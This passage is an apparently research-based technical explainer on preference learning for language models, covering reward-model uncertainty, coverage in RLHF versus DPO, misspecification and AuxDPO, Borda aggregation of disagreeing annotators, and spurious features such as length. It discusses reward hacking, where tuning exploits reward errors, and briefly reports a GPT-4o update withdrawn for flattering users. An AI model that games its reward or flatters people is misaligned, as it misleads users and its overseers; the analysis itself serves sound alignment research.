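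A real language model gets its features from pretraining, and the comparisons don't test whether those features extend correctly to new responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained T5, an early Google language model, five times from scratch with different random seeds, then fitted five reward models to each copy. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the best of the same 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time, both for summaries and for an assistant's answers. Some of these disagreements must be near-ties, but the other models also scored the chosen output clearly lower than the model that had chosen it. Reward models that shared a pretraining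 run agreed more, so the random seed used in pretraining partly determined what the comparisons had left open.

Somewhat newer reward models also score the same response differently after training on the same preferences. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten such models built on Gemma-2B-it. The variance of their scores for a given response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a response that scores 2 points higher than another has an 88% chance of winning, compared with 50% when the scores are equal. Some of the variance comes from harmless constant shifts in a model's scores, but it remained substantial when the comparison ruled those shifts out.

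Pukdee and colleagues propose a number for how much the comparisons leave open once shared features are taken into account. They call it connectivity:

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\text{mean squared gap between } f\text{'s and } g\text{'s reward differences on the compared pairs}}{\text{variance of } f-g \text{ over the test responses to a prompt}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ range over all the reward functions the model can express. If two of them agree on every compared pair but disagree elsewhere, as (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 6, 5) do, $\lambda$ is zero. Pukdee and colleagues prove an error bound proportional to $1/\lambda$.

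They also measured it on real data by fitting a linear reward to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's internal features, using 10,000 pairs from one dataset at a time. They tested each fitted reward on pairs from UltraFeedback, using another reward model to determine which response in each pair was better.

| Training comparisons | Connectivity to test pairs (×10⁻⁴) | Average reward margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
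| HH-RLHF | 3.30 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.85 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.14 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 8.96 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

SHP, whose preferences come from Reddit votes, did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to its higher connectivity. But they compared only four datasets, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperformed HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. In their simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

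### When chance makes an average response look excellent

The verdicts that a dataset does contain are noisy. If annotators compare each of 800 average responses three times with others of the same quality, every verdict is a coin toss. About one in eight, or 100 responses, will then win all three comparisons despite being no better than the rest.

Suppose a pool contains 800 average responses and 20 excellent ones, each of which beats an average response 95% of the time. If every response is compared with an average one three times, about 100 of the average responses and 17 of the excellent ones will have perfect records. Anyone who picks at random from those with perfect records will get an average response about 85% of the time. With ten comparisons each, about 12 of the excellent responses would still have perfect records, and fewer than one of the 800 others would, on average.

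Held-out accuracy does little to reveal this, because it averages over all kinds of pairs. Optimisation favours the responses with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only because of random error. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 sampling then picks a response whose score is on average about 1.8 too high. RLHF has a similar effect, because a response's probability in its solution grows exponentially with the estimated reward, including any error.

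*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) distinguishes two errors of this kind, which it calls Type I and Type II reward hacking. In Type I, a poor response that appears rarely in the data looks good by chance, and tuning makes it more probable. In Type II, a good response that appears rarely looks poor by chance, and tuning makes it less probable, which can leave the model worse than it was before tuning.

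Rashidinejad and Tian's proofs use one prompt and three responses with rewards between 0 and 1. For Type I, the data cover the best responses well, but a poor response may appear in only one comparison. Even if the other response's reward is higher by 1, the poor one is preferred 27% of the time. They prove that, for a dataset of any size, DPO and several of its variants have a probability of at least $1/(e(1+e))$, about 10%, of producing a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below that of the best available policy. For Type II, they start from a model that is already the best available and prove that tuning lowers its average reward by more than 0.1, with the same minimum probability.

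Staying close to the reference policy does not prevent either error, because the KL penalty measures distance from that policy, not from the data. If the reference policy gives each of three responses a third of the probability, raising the poor one to 60% and splitting the rest equally produces a KL divergence of only 0.15. A language model may be better protected than these examples suggest, because each response in the proofs has its own parameter, whereas a network's score for a rare response also depends on evidence from similar ones. But shared features can also spread a mistake, since a response that wins a comparison by chance raises the scores of similar responses.

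### Covering every response, or only those near the reference policy

Song and colleagues give coverage a formal definition. They assume that the responses in the training comparisons come from the reference policy, and call coverage global if there is a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}} \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{, prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

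Local coverage requires such a bound only for policies within a KL divergence $k$ of the reference policy. Its constant, $C_k$, is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

Global coverage is an extremely strong requirement because it applies to every policy, including one that always produces the reference policy's least probable response. $C_{\text{glo}}$ is therefore at least as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous even for short texts.

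Suppose that the learned reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference policy. Song and colleagues prove that the resulting policies fall short of the ideal one, on the RLHF objective, by at most the order of

$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for DPO}, \qquad C_k\sqrt{\varepsilon} \ \text{ for RLHF, with } k = \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

where the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. The value of $k$ follows from a short argument. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference policy, which pays no penalty. Its own penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence, therefore cannot exceed the largest possible gain in score, which is $2R$.

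DPO has no such limit, as the paper's counterexample shows. Suppose there are three possible responses, and both the reference policy and the ideal policy write only the first two. Now consider a policy whose implicit reward for each of those two is too low by a small amount, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Each is then $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times as probable as it should be, and the lost probability goes to the third response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy writes the third response 9.5% of the time if the error $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.01, and 63% of the time if it is 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite, yet the DPO loss is the same as for the ideal policy, because both implicit rewards are too low by the same amount and their difference is therefore correct.

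RLHF avoids this outcome because it samples from the policy during training, so any probability the policy gives the third response incurs the penalty. The proof needs bounded scores because an infinite score for the third response would outweigh the penalty. This assumption is reasonable, since developers usually clip or normalise rewards.

The counterexample shows that a bad policy can satisfy the accuracy condition. Gopalan and colleagues object that it is unclear whether DPO could ever output that policy, and Rashidinejad and Tian object that the counterexample relies on events whose probability approaches zero. The infinite divergence is also an artefact, since a language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability.

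Still, the drift it describes seems to occur. In the second simulation above, DPO moved probability to uncompared responses. Song and colleagues also trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, with and without an extra KL penalty computed on the model's own outputs. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the extra penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, averaged over three runs. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. RLHF did better still in other researchers' runs, which Song and colleagues take as a hint that coverage may not explain all of RLHF's advantage.

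Local coverage can also be a weak guarantee. A policy can give 10% of its probability to a response with a reference probability of $e^{-50}$, making that response about $5 \times 10^{20}$ times as probable, and still have a KL divergence from the reference of less than 5. So the theory explains why RLHF is safer than DPO when the data are narrow, but it doesn't usefully quantify how safe. Gopalan and colleagues also show that DPO can fail even with perfect coverage if annotators compare some pairs much more often than others.

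### Why the best-fitting reward can give a bad policy

Fitting a reward model with the logistic loss is a case of maximum likelihood estimation. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Write $z_i$ for the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimated weights $\hat\theta$ and the true weights $\theta^*$ satisfy

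$$(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta-\theta^*) \le C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

for some constant $C$. The right-hand side shrinks as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, which sounds reassuring. But $\Sigma$ counts an error in a feature's weight only to the extent that the compared responses differ in that feature. If they differ in it in just one of the $n$ comparisons, the squared error in its weight enters the left-hand side divided by $n$. The $n$ cancels, and the bound on that weight never tightens.

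An optimiser can exploit a weight that the comparisons leave undetermined. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 in reward on average, however large the dataset. If the choice uses a pessimistic estimate instead, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

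The pessimistic method considers all reward weights compatible with the data at a chosen confidence level. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these weights would give it, then picks the policy with the highest score. Suppose a response that has been compared many times has an estimated reward of 1 ± 0.1, and a response with one lucky win has an estimated reward of 3 ± 3. Maximum likelihood would select the second response because its estimate is higher, but the pessimistic method would select the first because its lower limit is 0.9 rather than 0.

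Pessimism protects against poor responses that look good, but it doesn't help identify good responses that look poor, and it will pass over an excellent response that has too few comparisons. The guarantee of Zhu and colleagues therefore requires that the data cover the ideal policy's responses. The set of compatible rewards also cannot be computed directly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in RLHF as a practical substitute, but the results of Rashidinejad and Tian show its limits. The penalty discourages responses that the reference policy rarely produces, which helps only if those are also the responses that annotators have rarely compared.

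### What more comparisons from the same source can fix

More data from the same source works well against noise in the verdicts on common responses. In the earlier example, going from three comparisons to ten removed nearly all the lucky responses.

The improvement is slow for rare responses. If a kind of response appears in one comparison out of every 100,000, a million comparisons will include it about ten times. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that no method that learns only from comparisons of the initial policy's responses can avoid this. In the worst case, once there is enough data, the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the learned one shrinks no faster than $C/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ measures how poorly the initial policy covers the ideal one. In their construction,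 $C$ grows roughly as $e^R$, where $R$ limits how far apart the two policies' parameters can be. Raising $R$ from 5 to 10 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed by about 150. However large the dataset, some responses will have appeared only once, so the two errors that Rashidinejad and Tian describe move to rarer responses without disappearing.

More data also cannot correct a wrong assumption about the form of preferences. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and then no set of rewards can fit all three preferences. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that either followed or departed from the Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the average error in the predicted chance of winning fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when preferences followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when they did not. The learned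 rewards came equally close to the best that the model allows in both cases.

If a source of comparisons never links two responses, and the network's features do not link them either, collecting more comparisons from that source will not determine how the two rank against each other. For example, no number of verdicts on A against B and on C against D can determine how A ranks against D, and comparing poems only with other poems never shows how a poem ranks against code. Only different comparisons can settle such questions, for instance ones that include the tuned model's current outputs.

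## How the choice of pairs decides what is learned

A pair that nobody compares puts no constraint on the learned rewards. Among the pairs that annotators do compare, how often each occurs affects the result when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces all the true preferences at once. A pair that supplies 90% of the comparisons has eighteen times the weight in the training loss of a pair that supplies 5%. If the model can fit both pairs, these weights stop mattering once there is enough data. If it can't, training sacrifices accuracy on the rare pair to fit the common one.

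### When fitting one pair spoils another

For DPO, Gopalan and colleagues turn this into an exact statement. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that a given network can express, and let $n(x,y,y')$ be the number of times annotators compare $y$ with $y'$. Suppose the verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model with a true reward $r^*$, and there is no limit on how many the developer collects. DPO then minimises the same weighted KL divergence as a reward model does, with the choice restricted to $\mathcal{R}$:

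$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{r^*}(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\,\Big\|\,P_{r}(y \text{ beats } y' \mid x)\Big)$$

This projects the true reward onto the nearest reward in $\mathcal{R}$, the set of rewards the network can express, just as a point outside a plane can be projected onto the nearest point on the plane. The comparison counts determine how distance is measured. If the true reward is itself in $\mathcal{R}$, every term can be zero and the counts have no effect.

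The paper's smallest example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. Before tuning, $\theta = 0$, so each response has probability 1/3 and the average reward is 2. Making response 1 more probable always makes response 2 less probable. The implicit reward differences are $\beta\theta$ between responses 1 and 3, $-\beta\theta$ between 2 and 3, and $2\beta\theta$ between 1 and 2. The corresponding true differences are 1, 2 and −1, and no value of $\theta$ matches all three.

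Suppose that $\beta = 10$ and annotators compare only responses 1 and 3. DPO fits that pair exactly by setting $\beta\theta = 1$, so $\theta = 0.1$. This value reverses both other pairs. The tuned model ranks response 1 above response 2 and response 3 above response 2, although response 2 is the best of the three. The average reward falls to

$$\frac{2e^{0.1} + 3e^{-0.1} + 1}{e^{0.1} + e^{-0.1} + 1} \approx 1.97$$

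Other proportions give other results:

| Comparisons | $\beta\theta$ | Probability of the best response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before tuning) | 0 | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| Only 1 with 3 | 1.00 | 30.1% | 1.97 |
| 90% 1 with 3, 5% each other pair | 0.60 | 31.3% | 1.98 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.43 | 34.8% | 2.01 |
| Only 1 with 2 | −0.50 | 35.0% | 2.02 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.53 | 35.1% | 2.02 |

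When only one pair is compared, no method could identify response 2 as the best, so the 90% row is more informative. In that row, the data cover every pair and determine all three rewards. A separate reward model with one free number per response would recover them, and RLHF would then improve the policy, whereas DPO makes it worse. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO makes the policy worse whenever more than about 65% of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3.

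The losses are small because $\beta = 10$ keeps the policy close to its starting point. At $\beta = 1$, comparing only responses 1 and 3 cuts the average reward to 1.85.

Even unlimited clean data does not help, because the proportions stay the same. Comparisons in the ratio 90 : 5 : 5 give a $\theta$ of about 0.06, and adding more only makes that estimate more precise. Better coverage does not help either, since the reference policy in this example already gives every response a third of the probability. RLHF avoids the problem because it uses the comparisons only to estimate the reward and then measures the average reward on the policy's own responses. If the estimate is accurate, that average cannot fall below its starting value. But a reward model too inflexible to fit every pair has the same weakness as DPO.

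### AuxDPO: extra variables to absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which rests on a property of RLHF. When the policy stays close to the reference policy, the solution depends on the rewards only through

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

which measures how a small change in each weight would change the average reward. Two reward functions that agree on this quantity lead to the same policy, however much they differ otherwise. AuxDPO therefore adds a free number $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response and requires that the $\delta$s contribute nothing to this quantity. They can take up the part of the true reward that the network has no means of expressing, and $\theta$ no longer has to compromise.

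In the three-response example, the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so responses 1 and 2 must have the same $\delta$. With $\beta\theta = -0.5$, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a constant. Adding $\delta$ values of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 gives rewards of exactly 2, 3 and 1. These rewards fit every pair regardless of the counts, and $\theta = -0.05$ is very nearly the RLHF solution.

In a real dataset, AuxDPO needs two extra numbers per comparison and a penalty that approximately enforces the requirement. Gopalan and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten possible answers. The untuned model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. Although DPO raised overall accuracy slightly, it lowered accuracy in five of the ten subjects for which they list results, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%)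 and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). AuxDPO raised accuracy in all ten. When the training pairs came from MMLU-Pro, the difference between the methods was smaller, 52.0% against 46.6%.

These results show that AuxDPO helps, particularly on unfamiliar data, but they are weaker evidence that misspecification was the problem. Two other variants of DPO also did clearly better than the original on unfamiliar questions, without correcting for misspecification. IPO, which aims for a fixed reward difference instead of an ever wider one, reached 31.7%. DPOP, which penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability, reached 32.6%. At least part of DPO's shortfall therefore probably has another cause.

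### One reward for people who disagree

Annotators disagree, although we have so far assumed that every verdict comes from a single true reward. A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, not the identity of the annotator. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity, instructions and passing moods.

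They prove that fitting one reward to such mixed verdicts ranks responses by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give each response any score, and pairs drawn uniformly at random. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a version in which the candidates for comparison come from any distribution $D$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best-fitting reward satisfies, for every response $y$,

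$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \text{ beats } z)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so the response with the higher Borda count gets the higher reward. Because the average runs over $D$, changing which responses appear as candidates can change how two responses rank, even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

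Suppose someone asks for a holiday recommendation. Response A suggests the coast, B suggests the mountains, and C gives the same advice as B in clumsier words. 60% of annotators prefer the coast and rank the responses A, B, C, while 40% prefer the mountains and rank them B, C, A. A therefore beats B in 60% of comparisons, and gets the higher reward if annotators see only these two.

When C is included and all three pairs are compared equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons against either rival. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%. B's best-fitting reward is about 0.31 higher than A's, which corresponds to a predicted 58% chance that B beats A. If A and B are equally common as candidates, B gets the higher reward whenever C makes up more than 20% of the candidates.

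The mountains win here because the data contain a second, worse answer that recommends them. Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem is likely with language models, because sampling many responses to a prompt tends to produce the same answer in several wordings. The number of wordings depends on the sampling and filtering, not on what people want.

The ranking also depends on how the dataset records disagreement. If several people judge each pair and the dataset keeps only the majority's choice, A beats both B and C every time and ranks first. According to Halpern and colleagues, keeping only the majority's choice replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of majority contests they win. The same votes can therefore rank A and B in opposite orders, depending on whether the developer keeps individual votes or only majorities.

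Neither ranking is obviously wrong. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and here B is at least everyone's second choice. But it ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of users and +20 to the rest. Its average value is 3.2, but users prefer an answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training discourages the chatbot from mentioning it. The two criteria agree when people disagree in the same way about every response, but they can diverge when some responses matter far more to a minority.

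The mix of pairs in a dataset can affect what a reward model learns in the same way as the mix of annotators. In HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the pairs and the less harmful response in the other half, but the reward model's input does not show which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half separately and on both together, then tested whether each model scored a harmful response higher than a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into misbehaving.

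| Training comparisons | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each response instead of one. On the mixed data, the response itself explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, so the method can detect that a dataset mixes different standards. It can also be used more cautiously, by ranking responses by the bottom end of the range instead of the average. With this change, one version of the method ranked the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time instead of 32.1%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. These figures describe only the reward models' rankings, as the researchers did not tune a chatbot on them.

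*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad the outcome can get as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves. In a case modelled on the paper's, nearly everyone values response *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, but one person in 5,000 values *b* at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with utility differences multiplied by 10. People choose *a* over *b* 73% of the time. But if *c* appears as a candidate 100,000 times as often as *a* or *b*, the rewards of *a* and *b* depend almost entirely on how each does against *c*. Because of the few people who prefer *b*, it wins 0.025% of those comparisons and *a* only 0.022%, so *b* gets the higher reward. If the reference policy almost never writes *c* and the tuned model must stay close to that policy, RLHF selects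 *b*, whose average utility is 1/500 that of *a*.

This construction requires an extreme mismatch between the responses that annotators compare and those the model can write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem. This method estimates the chance that any response beats any other, without reducing these chances to scores. It then looks for a policy that no other policy close to the reference beats on average. With the same multiplier of 10, it guarantees about a fifth of the best achievable average utility, whichever pairs the developer chose. No method can guarantee more if each person gives only one verdict and there are many possible responses.

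The guarantee still requires enough comparisons of the rarest responses to estimate their chances well. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) group Nash learning and RLHF together as methods that directly optimise a form of win rate. They report that such methods perform worse in practice than their theoretical advantages suggest because they are hard to optimise.

### Preferences that go in a circle

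A single score also forces preferences into a ranking. Zhang and Ranganath point out that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C about 78% of the time. Real preferences need not follow this rule, and can even form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that cycles arise when different attributes decide different comparisons.

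For example, suppose that three responses rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for tone, and that a person usually chooses the response that is better on two of the three. This person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If each preference holds 70% of the time and all three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards are equal and predict a 50% chance for each response in every pair. If the dataset instead has ten times as many comparisons of A with B and of B with C as of C with A, the fitted rewards rank A first and predict that A beats C 78% of the time, although the person chooses C over A 70% of the time. Which response ranks first depends on which pair is rare, so whoever assembles the dataset in effect chooses the top-ranked response.

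Some datasets rule out this kind of conflict by design. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a set of rewards can match every preference in the data if the winning and losing responses to each prompt come from two separate sources, sampled independently. The matching reward is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities with which the two sources write $y$. The comparisons behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, which pair a large Qwen model's answers with a small one's, have roughly this design. The reward that such data teach is how much more likely the large model is to write a response than the small one. It is perfectly consistent, but it is a fact about two models, and replacing the small model with another would change it. It matches quality only to the extent that the large model's characteristic responses are also the better ones. Pukdee and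 colleagues warn that pairs in which someone edited the losing response to produce the winner break the independence condition, so the Bradley–Terry model may not suit them.

### What verdicts without magnitudes leave out

More careful data collection may not solve the problem. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, by Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), uses voting theory to show that comparisons can be insufficient even when they are unlimited, free of error, available on request for any pair, and unaffected by disagreement among annotators.

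In their analysis, a pretrained model has a fixed set of strategies for answering, and tuning changes which strategy it applies to which question. The model cannot tell all questions apart, so it must sometimes use one strategy for a whole group of them. Each question then acts like a voter, and the strategies are the candidates. Take three questions that the model cannot distinguish and three strategies with these scores:

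| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

C has the highest total, but A has the highest Borda count, so RLHF would choose A. A different algorithm could choose C. But if C scored only 0.1 on each question, every comparison would come out the same, while C's total would be 0.3 and A would be the right choice. No algorithm that receives only comparisons can distinguish these two situations.

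Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem gets worse as the number of strategies grows. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some objective on which the result is worse than the best achievable by a factor of at least the order of $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. The proof assumes that there are far more possible questions than the model can treat individually. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that no algorithm using only comparisons can always select the most preferred model, because comparisons do not show how to weigh a gain on one prompt against a loss on another.

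Noise in people's choices is the most important way around the impossibility result. If people choose the better response 95% of the time when it is much better and 55% when it is slightly better, the size of the difference can be inferred from how often they choose the better response. The Bradley–Terry model assumes such a relationship. Zhao and colleagues reply that nobody can verify the relationship between noise and magnitude, and that the impossibility result holds again if the relationship is slightly different. Numerical ratings are more dependable, and the number required grows only with $(\log m)^2$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. Going from 100 strategies to 10,000 makes the worst-case shortfall ten times as large but only quadruples the number of ratings needed to prevent it.

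They suspect that this is one reason why preference training has done little for reasoning. Backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or correct it, resembles strategy C because it helps over many problems but is wasted effort on most single ones. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and used Gemini 2.0 Pro as the annotator. It preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. However, the selection of pairs contributes to this result, because both answers were always correct and the test therefore left out every case in which backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong.

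### Whether a large network escapes the problem

One could object that the three-response example fails because a single parameter controls three probabilities, whereas real networks have billions of parameters. A large model might express the true reward closely enough that the comparison counts would not matter.

This objection is strong for the training pairs. Language models have far more weights than a preference dataset has responses, so small changes to the weights can generally produce any pattern of implicit rewards on the training responses. DPO could then fit every pair, and the only $\delta$s that exactly satisfied AuxDPO's requirement would be zero. The AuxDPO code includes a device to stop the $\delta$s from shrinking to zero, which makes it less certain that the method works for the reason its theory gives.

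The network's ability to fit the training pairs does not extend to the wider distribution. There are vastly more possible responses than weights, so a change that improves the model on one kind of comparison affects others. Training for only one pass, or adjusting only a small set of added weights, also leaves much of the network's flexibility unused. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during a DPO run, and performance on some of them worsened steadily throughout. Trade-offs between pairs would produce this pattern, but overfitting or mistaken verdicts could produce a similar one.

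Gopalan and colleagues tested the role of capacity by varying how much of the network they trained. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as we would expect if misspecification were the problem. But it often still did better when they trained every weight. Either misspecification persists in a fully trainable network or AuxDPO helps in some other way, and the experiment cannot separate the two. It is therefore still unclear how much DPO loses to misspecification in a large model.

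A more flexible reward model does not solve the problems caused by disagreement and cycles. The Borda result already assumes that the model can give every response any score. In the holiday example, the model can score each of the three responses independently, yet the best fit still predicts that the mountains beat the coast 58% of the time, when 60% of people choose the coast. A larger network would only reproduce that prediction more exactly. To do better, the model would need information about who is asking, or the developer would have to stop giving each response a single score.

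## When the model learns what accompanies good answers

Even a network that fits every verdict in the training comparisons may do so by relying on a spurious feature, a property that accompanies the preferred responses without making them better. In the PRISM comparison, for example, it could rely on the length of the preferred answer instead of its correctness. Such a network ranks responses well where the pattern continues but may rank them badly where it doesn't.

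Length is the most familiar case. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) refers to earlier work in which models learned from comparisons only to write longer answers. Answers that agree with the user also tend to win comparisons, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered people too readily.

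Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, measured the effect of formatting by inserting small blue diamond emojis into training pairs. They used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF with one safe and one harmful response, and always marked the safe one as preferred. The safe response had more diamonds in about 97% of pairs. After DPO on these pairs, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct ranked 96.1% of unseen pairs correctly when the diamonds followed the same pattern, but only 71.1% when the response with more diamonds was chosen at random.

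### How a spurious feature gains weight

An earlier paper from the same group, *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026), explains how this can happen. It analyses DPO for a simplified language model in which a weighted sum of features determines how probable each response is. Causal features determine how good the response is, and the rest are spurious. Let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since tuning began and, for each comparison, let $\Delta$ be the winner's features minus the loser's. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\,\theta^\top\Delta)$.

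The logistic function has no simple solution in general, but near zero it is almost a straight line, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$. As long as the model's reward differences stay small, the average loss reaches its minimum when

$$\Sigma\,\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$$

Suppose there is one causal feature, quality ($c$), and one spurious feature, length ($s$). The weight on length is then

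$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

Here $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are the average amounts by which winners are better and longer than losers. $\Sigma_{cc}$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ are the average squared differences in quality and length, and $\Sigma_{cs}$ is the average product of the two differences, which is positive if better responses tend to be longer.

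Moya and colleagues identify two ways in which length can gain weight. The first is mean bias, where winners are longer on average ($\mu_s \neq 0$), so length helps to predict the verdict. The second is leakage, where length correlates with quality ($\Sigma_{cs} \neq 0$), so length can receive a weight even if winners are not longer than losers on average. Because of the minus sign in the formula, leakage lowers the weight on length when better responses tend to be longer, which works against mean bias.

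### When mean bias and leakage cancel

According to the paper's main theorem, the weight on spurious features is "generically" nonzero if there is either mean bias or leakage. This means that if someone picked $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ at random, the chance of getting a weight of exactly zero would be nil. In the two-feature case, the weight vanishes only if

$$\mu_s = \frac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c$$

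The right-hand side is the length difference that the winners' advantage in quality would predict. With several features, the condition becomes $\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\mu_c$.

Suppose that the average squared differences are both 1, their average product is 0.5, and winners are better by 0.4 on average. Winners should then be longer by 0.2 simply because they are better. With $\beta = 1$, the weights depend as follows on how much longer they actually are:

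| Winners' average extra length | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.53 | 1.07 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the length gap between winners and losers is 0.2, the model gives length no weight, even though length correlates with quality and on its own helps to predict the verdict. When the gap is 0.3, the model gives length 40% as much weight as quality. When there is no gap, it gives length a negative weight, because winners that are better than losers but no longer must be short for their quality.

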